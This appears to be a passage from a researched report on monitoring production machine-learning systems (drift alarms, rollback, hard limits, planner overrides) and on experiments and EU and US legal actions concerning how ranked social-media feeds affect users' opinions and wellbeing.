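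Drift alarms can also go off when nothing has changed. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on a public set of income records. Every day's batch came from the same data, so all alarms were false. With 50 records a day, the PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days. The average number of days with an alarm fell to 12 with 150 records, 1.6 with 200 and 0.4 with 250. Small samples vary by chance, and when the data are split into ten groups, this alone produces an average PSI of about 9 divided by the number of records, or 0.18 for 50 records. A team that monitors each product in each shop can easily have fewer than 50 records a day.

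Significance tests did better in Singh's simulation, with false alarms on less than one day in 30 on average. But with large samples, they also flag changes that make no practical difference. With 10 million visits a day, for example, a rise in the app's share from 50% to 50.1% is more than six standard errors.

### Calibration and late outcomes

If a recommender predicts a total of 30,000 clicks across a million items but only 27,000 arrive, its predictions are too high, because chance would rarely move the total by more than about 500. Breck and colleagues recommend checking this within groups as well as overall, because overestimates for one group can cancel out underestimates for another.

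The check is harder for an ordering system because stock limits sales. If a shop stocks exactly the 90% forecast, recorded sales can't exceed that forecast, however high demand is. The shop should instead count how often products sell out, which should be about one period in ten. If they sell out in one period in four, the forecasts are too low.

Clicks arrive within seconds, but other outcomes take weeks to appear. Suppose a faulty recommender starts suggesting shoes that fit badly, and the share of orders that customers return rises from 20% to 30%. If a tenth of returns arrive in the first week, 500 orders would produce 15 returns by then instead of 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The full difference, 150 returns instead of 100, would be obvious, but only after weeks of bad recommendations. Subscription cancellations can take even longer, since people may wait until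 the next payment is due.

The US retailer Target gets earlier warnings by having a language model judge its recommendations (Nesen, Reddy and colleagues, *MOSS*, 2026). Every four hours, the model scores a sample of them from 1 to 10 for how well each recommended product fits the one a customer is viewing. Oven cleaner recommended alongside a six-pack of beer scored 1. The software warns staff if the average score falls at least 1.5 points below the past week's average. It also warns them if the score rises by 2 points, because a sudden improvement is more likely to be a data error than a real gain.

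Target's software checks for slow declines separately, by warning staff when the past week's average score is at least 1 point below the past month's. If the score fell by 0.1 points a day, it would never be more than about 0.4 points below the past week's average, but after a month the past week's average would be about 1.15 points below the past month's.

The scores are a proxy for what shoppers think. The language model's provider could also change the model without notice, which might shift the scores even if the recommendations stayed the same.

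### Faults that an average hides

If a fault halves purchases for 0.5% of users, who normally buy as much as everyone else, total purchases fall by 0.25%. Nobody will notice that fall if the daily total normally varies by 2%. Even if the fault continued, the average fall would take about 256 days to reach two standard errors. But if the group's purchases normally vary by 10% a day, a 50% fall in them is noticeable on the first day.

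Companies therefore set separate alarms for segments such as countries, devices and product categories. More segments mean more false alarms. Suppose a company has 200 segments whose daily figures follow bell curves. If each alarm is set at two standard deviations below normal, four or five will go off by chance on an average day. At four standard deviations, there would be only about one false alarm every five months. The 50% fall would still trigger an alarm, but a 30% fall no longer would.

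Target found a fault in its recommender that affected products few people buy. Low scores were concentrated in a few categories, and engineers traced them to a calculation error in one step. These products had so little traffic that the problem could easily have gone unnoticed in the overall click rate. A team at Google had no way to detect poor predictions in a single country, and realised this only when Breck and colleagues interviewed it.

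Segment alarms depend on someone defining the right segments. If a fault affects only Spanish speakers using old tablets, separate alarms for language and device may both fail to go off.

### When there are too many alarms

In one representative run, Target's system flagged 28% of 1,773 recommendations, or about 500. Six such runs a day would produce about 3,000 alerts. Target chose a version of the language model's prompt that produces fewer alerts, partly so that staff could keep up. In a test against human ratings, the original prompt flagged 24% of recommendations and found 75% of the bad ones, while the chosen version flagged 20% and found 58%.

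Experts reviewed 116 alerts from the original version and considered 98 worth acting on, although only 65 met the strict definition of a bad recommendation. Nesen and colleagues have not yet tested how quickly the drift warnings detect real faults or how often they are false.

Most other monitoring methods have weaker evidence. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources, 78 of which presented a method or tool. Forty-five of those 78 included no formal evaluation, and only nine evaluated monitoring in live use. The review also found that software does much of the problem detection, while people still do much of the investigation and repair.

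### Hard limits and rate limits

A hard limit takes effect at once, whereas an alarm leaves a faulty system running and doing damage until someone responds. A retailer might block any order above five times a product's usual weekly sales, any price below a set minimum, or any advertising spending above a daily amount. A built-in restraint like DeepStock's base-stock formula makes extreme orders less likely but doesn't rule them out.

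Hard limits also block good decisions. Suppose a company places a million orders a week, of which 100 are badly wrong and 2,000 are unusually large for a good reason, such as a concert tour. A limit that stops 90 of the bad orders and all 2,000 of the large, correct ones holds up 2,090 orders, 96% of which are correct. Checking them at five minutes each would take staff about 174 hours a week.

Limits on single orders also miss small errors that affect many products at once. In the newsvendor example, a wrong leftover cost raised an order from 113 to 137 blouses, which no sensible limit for one product would block. Across 10,000 such products, the total rose by 21%, so a limit on the total units or money committed in one round could have stopped it. A limit must also be set fairly close to normal use, unlike the daily budgets that failed to protect Meta's advertisers.

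A rate limit restricts how fast something can change. If a shop's software can cut a price by at most 10% an hour, a £10 item falls to £9 in the first hour and takes 66 hours to reach a penny, which gives staff time to notice. But the shop would need five hours to match a competitor's 40% price cut.

### Rollback, fallback and stopping

According to Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety*, the company's machine-learning platform supports over 400 uses and makes more than 15 million predictions a second at peak. At that rate, a bad release can do a lot of damage before an engineer notices. Uber has therefore built software that releases new features automatically and can reverse a release if something goes wrong. The software needs data from about 18,000 users to establish with 90% confidence that a release hasn't made a measure averaging around 0.8 more than 3% worse. If half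 of those users have the new version, a fault that affects 1 user in 1,000 would reach only about nine people, so the software could easily approve the release.

Automatic rollback also reverses some harmless releases. If the software checks 20 independent measures, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, and any single alarm triggers a rollback, it will reverse about 18% of harmless releases.

Meta's HawkEye tool compares when a business measure fell with when new versions of each model went live, which usually leaves only a few possible causes (Meta, 2023). Staff can then restore an older version. This helps immediately, but an old model's predictions get worse as conditions change. Meta therefore has to manage the freshness of its advertising models as well as their quality (Meta, 2024). A rollback also can't undo decisions the system has already made, such as orders that suppliers have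 shipped.

Restoring an older version doesn't help if the fault is in an input that both versions need. The company then needs a fallback that works without that input. It might use last season's sales as the forecast, which may be acceptable for a day but expensive for a month. Breck and colleagues recommend regularly comparing the main model with a very simple one, which would also help keep a simple fallback working.

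*Designing a double deep reinforcement learning selection tool for resilient demand prediction* (Benziane, Lardeux and colleagues, 2025) describes software that automatically chooses one of six models for each prediction, using the past 35 days of demand and the models' forecasts. This could help when different models suit different conditions, but it can't replace a fallback if all six models use the same faulty sales records.

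A stop switch turns off automated decisions altogether. Someone has to decide in advance what will replace them, because a shop that stops ordering will run out of stock. The shop could repeat last week's orders, for example, and a social network could show posts in time order. Breck and colleagues advise staff to practise rollbacks in normal conditions because they will need to do them in emergencies, and the same applies to using stop switches. In a drill on a few hundred products, staff might discover that orders already in the queue still go out. Orders for those products would probably be somewhat worse that day.

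### Retraining and correcting a live forecast

How often to retrain a model depends on how quickly its results get worse. Breck and colleagues suggest giving small groups of users models of different ages and comparing the results. If a week-old model does almost as well as a new one, daily retraining gains little. Retraining very infrequently is also risky, because if one engineer retrains a model by hand once or twice a year and then leaves, the remaining staff may not be able to repeat the process.

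Frequent retraining on recent data gives a single corrupted day more influence. Suppose a fault records every sale twice for one day. An average of the past 90 days rises by 1.1%, while an average of the past seven days rises by 14%. Exponential smoothing with a weight of 0.3 on the newest day raises the forecast by 30%. Restoring yesterday's model fixes the forecast only until the next retraining, which will use the same records unless staff correct or remove them.

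A retrained model needs a check before it goes live. Comparing it with the previous version catches sudden drops in accuracy, but a model that loses 0.5% with each retraining could pass every comparison and be 9.5% worse after 20 rounds. Breck and colleagues therefore recommend also checking each version against a looser threshold to catch slow declines.

A company can also correct forecasts between retrainings. *A Predict-then-Correct Loop Based on Few-Shot Continuous Contextual Bandit for Demand Forecasting* (Lei, Ma and Jackson, 2026) leaves the forecasting model unchanged and uses a second network to adjust its output. If the forecast is 100 and the network outputs a correction of −0.2, the new forecast is 80. The network learns from five or seven days of recent results and from similar products. It updates only a small share of its parameters, so a few unusual days don't erase what it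 learned earlier. The corrected forecast is limited to between zero and three times the original.

In tests on past data from Walmart and a beverage company, the method reduced one standard measure of forecast error by 9.52% on average. Lei and colleagues left out products with long gaps between sales, and a test on past data can't show how the method's own corrections would affect later sales. In live use, the method could speed up the feedback loop in which stockouts lower the forecast, unless the company corrected the sales records first.

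### What people can still review

People can't review millions of decisions, so companies send them exceptions, such as orders that exceed a limit. Twenty planners who each check 100 orders a day can cover 1% of 200,000 daily orders, which is roughly Alibaba's volume. They will miss most errors if the rules select the wrong 1%, so staff should also check a random sample of orders that no rule flagged. If 300 of these contain no errors, their overall error rate is probably below 1%, which could still mean almost 2,000 bad orders a day.

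Planners sometimes have information that the model lacks, but they can also make forecasts worse by reacting to random changes, or order too much because they expect blame for empty shelves. Amazon's account of its early automated buying doesn't show whether the orders that staff changed turned out better.

To measure whether planners' overrides make forecasts more accurate, a company needs to save both the original forecast and the planner's version. If the model forecasts 100 units, a planner raises this to 150 and demand is 130, the override reduces the error from 30 to 20. Comparing changed forecasts with unchanged ones would be misleading, because planners tend to change forecasts for products whose demand is hard to predict.

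Stockouts can also make a bad override look good. Suppose a planner cuts a forecast from 150 to 100, the shop stocks 100 units, and customers want 150. The shop sells 100, so the planner's forecast appears exactly right. A fairer test would apply a random half of the proposed overrides and compare stockouts and leftover goods between the two halves. The company would have to ignore some good overrides during the test, and planners would need a way to exempt urgent cases such as a product recall.

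## What ranked feeds do to the people who use them

A company can monitor whether its recommender still works as designed, but monitoring doesn't show how the design affects the people who use it. To find that out, researchers have to give similar people different feeds and compare the groups afterwards. Several teams have done this since 2020, mostly in the United States and mostly to study political opinions.

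### Switching X's ranked feed on and off

In 2023, X users could choose between the ranked "For You" feed and a "Following" feed, which showed posts from followed accounts in time order. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used this choice to run an experiment without the company's help. That summer they paid active US users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 of them completed the final survey.

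Before the experiment, 76% of participants had used the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could measure what happens when people start using the ranked feed and when they stop. The table compares people who switched feeds with people who started on the same feed and stayed on it.

| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched to ranked | Effect of switching on, in points (95% interval) | Effect of switching off, in points |
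|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses X no less than before | 76.8% | 82.1% | +5.2 (0.7 to 9.7) | −1.6 |
| Share of policy priorities that match Republicans' | 37.8% | 42.5% | +4.7 (0.7 to 8.7) | +0.9 |
| Finds the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | +5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) | −1.0 |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | +7.4 (1.8 to 13.0) | −0.8 |
| Follows any conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | +3.7 (0.5 to 7.0) | +0.2 |

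The Republican priorities included inflation, immigration and crime. On an index combining all the questions on policy and current events, switching the ranking on moved opinion 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, enough to take someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Switching the ranking off had no statistically significant effects.

The ranking changed what people thought about issues in the news, but neither switch had a detectable effect on the survey's measures of party loyalty or affective polarisation. Affective polarisation is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one.

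Only 1,206 people started on the chronological feed, so the estimated effects of switching to the ranked feed are imprecise. The true effect on views of the Trump investigations could be anywhere from under one point to over ten. Estimates that barely reach statistical significance in a small sample also tend to be too high.

Republicans and independents seem to account for the shift. Democrats' views barely changed, but the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably. A larger increase in conservative content can't explain the difference, because the ranking raised the conservative share of political posts more for Democrats (from 5.4% to 9.3%) than for Republicans and independents (from 52.4% to 54.2%).

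### Why switching it off did not reverse the shift

Some participants installed a browser extension that collected the first 100 posts they would see in the ranked and chronological feeds. Political activists wrote 27.3% of the posts in the ranked feed and 21.5% in the chronological one. News organisations accounted for 11.3% of the ranked feed and 26.7% of the chronological one. Conservative posts were more common in the ranked feed (17.1% against 14.6%), while the share of liberal posts was only one percentage point higher.

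People who switched to the ranked feed began to follow more conservative accounts, especially activists. A chronological feed shows posts from every followed account, so these choices continue to affect what people see after they leave the ranked feed. Gauthier and colleagues checked this by looking at the chronological feeds of people who had started on that setting. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points higher (95% interval 2.6 to 15.5) for those the experiment had moved to the ranked feed.

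People who had used the ranked feed for years probably already followed such accounts, so when they switched to time order, they still saw much of the content the ranking had led them to. The difference between the two switches is also too large to be just noise. Switching the ranking off had an estimated effect of 0.017 on the combined index, with an interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06, which excludes a reversal of 0.12.

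Another possibility is that people who choose a chronological feed respond differently to ranking. They were older, more educated and more likely to use X for news. Adjusting for these differences didn't change the results, but the two groups may differ in ways the survey didn't measure, such as how much they like to control what they see. A stronger test would switch the ranking on for chronological users, then switch it off for a random half of them.

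### Why Facebook and Instagram gave a different answer

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment during the 2020 US election that replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for random groups of Facebook and Instagram users. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). As mentioned earlier, the chronological group used the platforms less and saw more untrustworthy content. They also saw more political content and, on Facebook, less uncivil content. Yet the study found no significant change in polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes over the three months.

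Other experiments in the same project had similar results. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports that cutting posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third had no detectable effect on eight measures of attitudes among 23,377 users. In another experiment, removing reshared posts reduced how much people knew about the news but didn't change their political attitudes.

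Participants' earlier exposure to ranking explains much of the apparent conflict between the Meta and X experiments. Guess and colleagues found no political effect when they took ranking away from people who were already used to it, and Gauthier and colleagues found the same on X. Gauthier and colleagues found an effect only when they switched ranking on, which the Meta experiment didn't test, so it is unknown whether switching on Facebook's ranking would have shifted opinions.

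The studies also measured somewhat different outcomes. Both looked at affective polarisation and found no effect on it. The changes on X were in policy priorities and views of current events, which Gauthier and colleagues think are easier to change than feelings about parties.

About half of the posts in the X participants' feeds were political, while posts linking to political news made up 3.9% of what US adults saw on Facebook, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023). The definitions don't match, since a political post need not link to news, but a change to the ranking probably affects far less political content on Facebook than on X.

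An earlier study found that Twitter's ranking favoured right-wing content before Elon Musk bought the company, so his ownership can't be the whole explanation. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), argues that ranking by engagement amplifies whatever political content is already prominent. In a country where left-wing content is more prominent, the same kind of ranking could favour the left.

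The timing of the experiments may matter too. Opinions can be hard to change in the last weeks of a presidential campaign, when people have already heard most of the arguments. But other researchers did change attitudes on X during the 2024 campaign, so an election doesn't always prevent an effect. Facebook has also changed since 2020, and *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) reports one such change. The X and Meta experiments differed in both platform and year, so comparing them can't show how much each contributed.

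Meta helped design the 2020 experiments, and the project's independent observer, Michael Wagner, concluded that the company's influence on the agenda had reduced the researchers' independence. He still considered the studies rigorous. Meta could not block findings, and the lead academics had the final say on what they published.

### Changing what the ranking promotes

A chronological feed is a crude alternative because it removes the useful parts of ranking along with the harmful ones. *What Can We Learn from the First Studies*, a commentary in Tech Policy Press, points out that such a feed does not penalize people who post constantly to get attention. Researchers have therefore started to keep the ranked feed and change only how it treats certain posts.

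In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to do this on X. *Science* published the study in 2025. The extension intercepted each participant's feed and sent it to a server, where a language model checked political posts for eight features, including hostility towards the other party and support for political violence. The researchers counted posts with at least four of these features as hostile. Such posts made up about a tenth of participants' feeds.

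The study lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, and the first three served as a baseline. After that, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed in one experiment, and in the other it added hostile posts that agreed with the participant's politics. Each experiment had its own control group. Participants rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100 degrees.

| Compared with the control group | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
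|---|---|---|
| People in the experiment, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party afterwards (95% interval) | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Anger while using the feed, out of 100 | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness while using the feed, out of 100 | −3.68 | +4.38 |

Both intervals for warmth come close to zero, so either result alone would be weak evidence. Together they are more convincing, because the two experiments changed exposure in opposite directions and warmth also shifted in opposite directions. The changes in anger and sadness no longer showed up in the survey after the experiment. Time on X, likes and reposts did not change significantly, although a study of this size could have missed a small drop that would matter to the company.

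These results are compatible with the finding that X's ranked feed had no effect on affective polarisation compared with its chronological feed. The chronological feed still contains hostile posts from followed accounts, whereas the extension pushed nearly all of them out of view.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer and larger test around the 2024 election. It randomly assigned 9,386 people to the normal feeds or to one of five alternative rankings, which worked on Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time for up to six months. Some rankings promoted constructive posts. Others inserted news from credible sources, or posts that both Republicans and Democrats would probably value.

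On average, the alternatives reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap in warmth towards the two parties by about 1.5 degrees, partly because people felt cooler towards their own party. The two rankings with significant individual effects were one that promoted constructive posts while demoting toxic ones (0.042) and one that added news (0.044).

The evidence for this reduction is modest. The researchers tested ten main outcomes. If these were independent and nothing had changed, there would still be a 40% chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% threshold. However, all five rankings moved polarisation in the same direction, and the effect was close in size to the one Piccardi and colleagues found. Stray and colleagues found no effect on news knowledge, empathy or support for political violence.

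Daily desktop use fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, but rose by 19 seconds on X. A ranking can reduce hostility and still give people a feed they like less. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (−0.038 standard deviations), mainly with the ranking that added news and the one that showed posts challenging political stereotypes.

Stray and colleagues compare the 1.5 degrees with the average rise in US polarisation, about 0.6 degrees a year, and conclude that the effect equals two and a half years of that trend. The comparison indicates how large the improvement is, but nobody has shown that it would last if the feeds went back to normal.

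### Wellbeing and use that people regret

The experiments that changed only the ranking found no significant effect on adults' wellbeing, but they don't rule out a small one. For people who switched to X's ranked feed, the interval for the effect runs from an improvement of about 0.04 standard deviations to a decline of 0.10.

Leaving a platform altogether slightly improves well-being. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* describes an experiment in which people in France deactivated Facebook during the 2022 presidential election. Combined with earlier studies, its results give an average gain of 0.05 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th to the 52nd percentile. If ranking accounts for only part of that gain, its effect would be too small for most of these experiments to detect.

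Compulsive use is harder to define, since a person can spend hours on an app and be happy with that choice. One test is whether people limit their own use when they can. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song gave adults a tool for limiting their phone use, and those who received it spent about 16% less time on popular apps. The economists estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, but they did not separate the effect of ranking from that of other features.

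The evidence on minors is weaker, because Guess, Piccardi, Stray and their colleagues recruited only adults. Most of what is known about teenagers comes from surveys. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2025, 45% of US teenagers said they spent too much time on social media. Almost half thought it had a mostly negative effect on people their age, but only 14% thought this was true for themselves. Teenagers may underestimate the harm to themselves or overestimate the harm to others, and the survey can't show which.

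Meta's researchers also asked teenagers directly. According to an internal 2019 slide, reported by The Wall Street Journal in 2021, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Meta replied that this figure covered only girls who already had such issues. The answers are a serious warning because they come from the company's own users, but people can't reliably tell how they would have felt without the app. The answers also don't isolate the effect of ranking, because they concern Instagram as a whole, and a girl may compare herself with photos from friends she chose to follow.

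### Separating the ranking from the rest of the app

A feed keeps people's attention through several features at once. Ranking picks the next video, autoplay starts it, and notifications bring people back. The videos themselves matter too, since a good series can keep someone watching without any recommender. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) found that students' mental health got worse when Facebook reached US colleges between 2004 and 2006. Facebook had no news feed for most of that time, so a ranking algorithm can't have been the main cause.

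The share that belongs to ranking may not even be a single number. Suppose people spend these amounts of time on an invented app:

| | No autoplay | Autoplay |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | 30 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Ranked feed | 35 minutes | 50 minutes |

Removing ranking from the full app reduces use by 15 minutes, and so does removing autoplay, but removing both reduces it by only 20. Each feature makes the other more effective, so 10 of the 20 minutes come from combining them. To measure this, a company would have to randomly assign users to versions with ranking only, autoplay only, both, or neither, and add more groups to test notifications.

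The 2020 experiments come closest to isolating the effect of ranking, because participants kept the same app and only the feed changed. People used both apps less without the ranked feed, but some of that time moved to TikTok and YouTube, which also rank their feeds. The late-night campaign in China also showed that a small change to a recommender can keep people on an app longer. Neither study measured whether people regretted the time they spent.

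### A few points across millions of people

About 21% of US adults, or 54 to 55 million people, say they use X, according to Science Media Centre Spain. The 5.5-point effect on views of the Trump investigations applies to people who start on the chronological feed, so applying it to all users, which gives 3 million, overstates how many minds the ranking changed. If people who start on that feed make up 24% of users, as in the experiment, there are about 13 million of them, and the ranking would change the views of around 700,000. Statistical uncertainty alone gives a range from 100,000 to 1.3 million, and the effect is probably smaller for people who rarely open the app.

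Small average effects can still matter at this scale. Suppose something lowers everyone's wellbeing by 0.05 standard deviations, and 10% of people were already below a level that doctors consider worrying. If wellbeing follows a bell curve, that share rises to about 10.9%. Among 300 million users, that is about 2.7 million more people, though hardly any of them would notice the change. The same average could also come from a large effect on a few people and none on the rest, which would call for a different response. Most of these experiments are too small to distinguish these two cases.

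Like the company tests of chronological feeds discussed earlier, these experiments don't measure how a new ranking would change what people post. If a platform stopped rewarding hostile posts, politicians and journalists might write fewer of them. Stray and colleagues expect this to make the benefits larger than those they measured, which is plausible but untested. But people who want attention could instead find other ways to provoke a response. Measuring such effects would take a long test across whole regions or countries, which outside researchers can't run with a browser extension.

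## Legal duties and outside checks

Platforms hold most of the evidence about what their feeds do, and without a legal duty they can choose what to publish. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires them to look for harm, explain their feeds and let outsiders check. Its strictest duties apply to very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

| Article | Duty | Example for a video feed |
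|---|---|---|
| 27 | Explain the recommender's main parameters in the terms and conditions | Users can read that viewing time affects what they see |
| 34 | Assess serious risks at least once a year | The company examines whether repeated videos on one subject harm mental health |
| 35 | Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks | It limits how often similar videos follow each other |
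| 37 | Pay for an independent audit every year | An outside firm checks whether the company met its duties |
| 38 | Offer a feed that doesn't use profiling | Users can choose videos that are popular in their country |
| 40 | Give regulators and approved researchers access to data | Researchers study which videos minors see |

Article 27 also covers many smaller platforms. Its "parameters" are criteria such as viewing time, not the values inside a neural network. A company must explain why some criteria matter more than others but doesn't have to publish their exact weights.

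Only 0.2% of TikTok's users use the option that Article 38 guarantees, according to an unnamed EU official cited in Infobae's *La Unión Europea acusó a TikTok de empujar a sus usuarios* (2026). The personalised feed is the default, so this figure doesn't show that the other 99.8% prefer profiling. Defaults can strongly affect what people use, as with Meta's hidden like counts.

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces these duties and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

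### The Commission's findings of 2026

When the European Commission believes that a company has broken the law, it first issues preliminary findings, a formal accusation that the company can answer before any decision. In 2026 it issued three about how feeds hold people's attention, which appear in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), and *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*.

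| Date | Platform | Main complaint | Changes the Commission suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February | TikTok | The company overlooked signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors use the app at night | Switch off infinite scroll over time, add effective screen-time breaks, adapt the recommender |
| 10 July | Facebook and Instagram | Time limits are easy to dismiss, and parental controls demand skill and effort | Switch off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, make the recommender less dependent on engagement |
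| 6 November | TikTok | The feed creates "rabbit holes", in which interest in a subject brings more and more of it | Rely more on stated preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal, test the algorithm regularly |

Both companies reject the findings. TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", according to *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). In a November statement carried by NDTV Profit, TikTok called the Commission's claims "fundamentally inaccurate" and a distortion of how the platform works.

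Meta replied that the Commission had not properly considered its Teen Accounts, which let parents block Instagram at night and cap daily use at 15 minutes. Duffy, in *Facebook and Instagram’s ‘addictive design’ may violate European law, EU Commission finds*, reports this reply along with a report by researchers at two US universities, which found that 66% of Instagram's safety tools for young people didn't work or were too hard to find. Duffy puts the maximum fine for Meta at more than $12 billion.

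*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that investigators studied about 20,000 videos for the November findings, with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. They chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, because the alleged harm comes from repetition. They also obtained internal documents, and one official said they had not needed the exact algorithm. The Commission keeps its test methods secret so that platforms can't prepare for them, so independent researchers can't repeat the tests, although TikTok can examine the evidence in the case file.

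TikTok's 2025 risk report shows how a company can complete an assessment without measuring the risk. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines the report, in which TikTok acknowledges that repeated videos on one subject can harm wellbeing even when each video is within the rules. But TikTok gives a single rating to a broad category that also includes long use and social comparison, and lowers that rating from medium-high to medium after counting its safeguards.

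TikTok's main safeguard is a set of "dispersion" models that break up runs of similar videos, but TikTok doesn't say how much repetition it allows. To support the lower rating, it cites removals of rule-breaking videos. Those removals don't show whether dispersion works, because dispersion applies to videos that TikTok leaves up. A better measure would be how often users still get five videos in a row on the same sad theme.

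Outsiders can learn more from internal documents. Bloomberg reported on a TikTok review concerning Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old American who took his own life in 2022 after the app had shown him a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. Martin recounts that Nasca was in a control group of about 10% of users from whom TikTok withheld changes intended to prevent such repetition. This doesn't establish that the changes would have saved him. It does show that users in a holdout group go without the change being tested, which matters far more when that change is a safeguard than when it is a new layout.

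### What would happen without viewing time

The Commission argues that TikTok's system gives more weight to viewing time than to a user's express wish to see less of something, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny*. TikTok's weights are not public, but in an invented example, a feed might add one point for each second of predicted viewing and each percentage point in the chance of a like, and subtract one point for each percentage point in the chance of a tap on "not interested".

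| Video | Predicted viewing | Chance of a like | Chance of "not interested" | Score | Score without viewing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme diet | 30 seconds | 5% | 12% | **23** | −7 |
| Recipe | 12 seconds | 6% | 2% | 16 | **4** |

When the ranking counts viewing time, the diet video replaces the recipe in first place, even though this user is six times as likely to reject the video.

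Even with the change, a user who likes every diet video would still get more of them, and the Commission names likes as part of the loop. A platform could also keep using viewing time indirectly, for example by predicting whether someone will finish a video or by training a model on lists of videos that people watched to the end. A binding order would have to cover such substitutes.

Removing viewing time would also leave the system with much less information about what people enjoy, because many watch without pressing anything. If it relied on comments instead, it could favour arguments, as Facebook's ranking did after 2018. TikTok could measure both effects by removing viewing time for a random group of users and comparing their runs of similar videos, complaints and survey answers with those of other users over several months.

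### How far enforcement has gone

inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien* reports that by early December 2026 the Commission had issued preliminary findings in 20 DSA cases and fined three companies: the online retailers AliExpress (€550 million) and Temu (€200 million), and X (€120 million). The Meta case on addictive design was still open. Infobae reported in late November that TikTok had not yet been fined under the DSA.

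Cases can also end in an agreement. On 30 November the Commission made Meta's promises to simplify the reporting of illegal content binding. Reporting had taken 11 to 20 clicks and must now take no more than two (The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*). Anyone can check that limit by counting clicks, but a promise to make a recommender "less engagement-oriented" would be much harder to verify.

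Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis of the July findings contestable. The DSA's articles don't mention autoplay or infinite scroll, so the Commission has to base any duty to change them on the DSA's general duties to assess and reduce risk. Its guidelines on protecting minors do recommend turning off autoplay, as another Verfassungsblog article (2026) notes, but they don't bind companies the way the DSA does. The proposed KIDS Act would be more explicit. Martin reports that it would forbid platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children.

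### The two US verdicts of March 2026

American courts have moved faster, though their cases have mostly led to payments rather than changes to feeds. In Los Angeles, a young woman known as K.G.M. argued that features such as endless scrolling, constant notifications and algorithmic amplification led her to use social media compulsively as a child and caused anxiety, depression and a distorted view of her body. The jury found Meta and YouTube negligent. Computer Weekly's *What an LA County Court case means for the future* reports $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, settled before the trial.

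New Mexico sued Meta for misleading the public about the risks its apps pose to minors, including sexual exploitation. On 24 March a jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law (KANW's *New Mexico judge orders Meta to pay $567M* (2026)). The jury set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each of 75,000 violations, a total of $375 million, according to ConsumerAffairs' *New Mexico court victory puts Meta under mounting legal pressure*. The total is therefore based on the number of violations rather than an estimate of damage to health.

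Neither verdict isolates the effect of ranking. The Los Angeles jury judged one person's experience of several features together, and the New Mexico jury judged what Meta had told the public.

### Why the immunity for user content did not apply

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. K.G.M. avoided this protection by suing over the design of the apps. Her argument works best for features such as autoplay, which starts the next video regardless of its content. New Mexico's consumer claim avoided it because the claim concerned Meta's own statements about safety.

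Ranking is harder to classify because it involves choosing among other people's posts. If a court treats that choice as publishing, Section 230 may give the company immunity. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court decided instead that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own speech, which Section 230 doesn't cover. But a company can then argue that the First Amendment limits what a court may order it to recommend.

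Both obstacles appeared in the second phase of the New Mexico case. On 6 August Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community, and ordered Meta to pay $567 million for treatment and prevention. Reuters' *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico* reports that he also limited teenagers' monthly use and restricted notifications. But according to KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026), he said Section 230 and the First Amendment prevented him from ordering changes to the algorithm, infinite scroll or autoplay.

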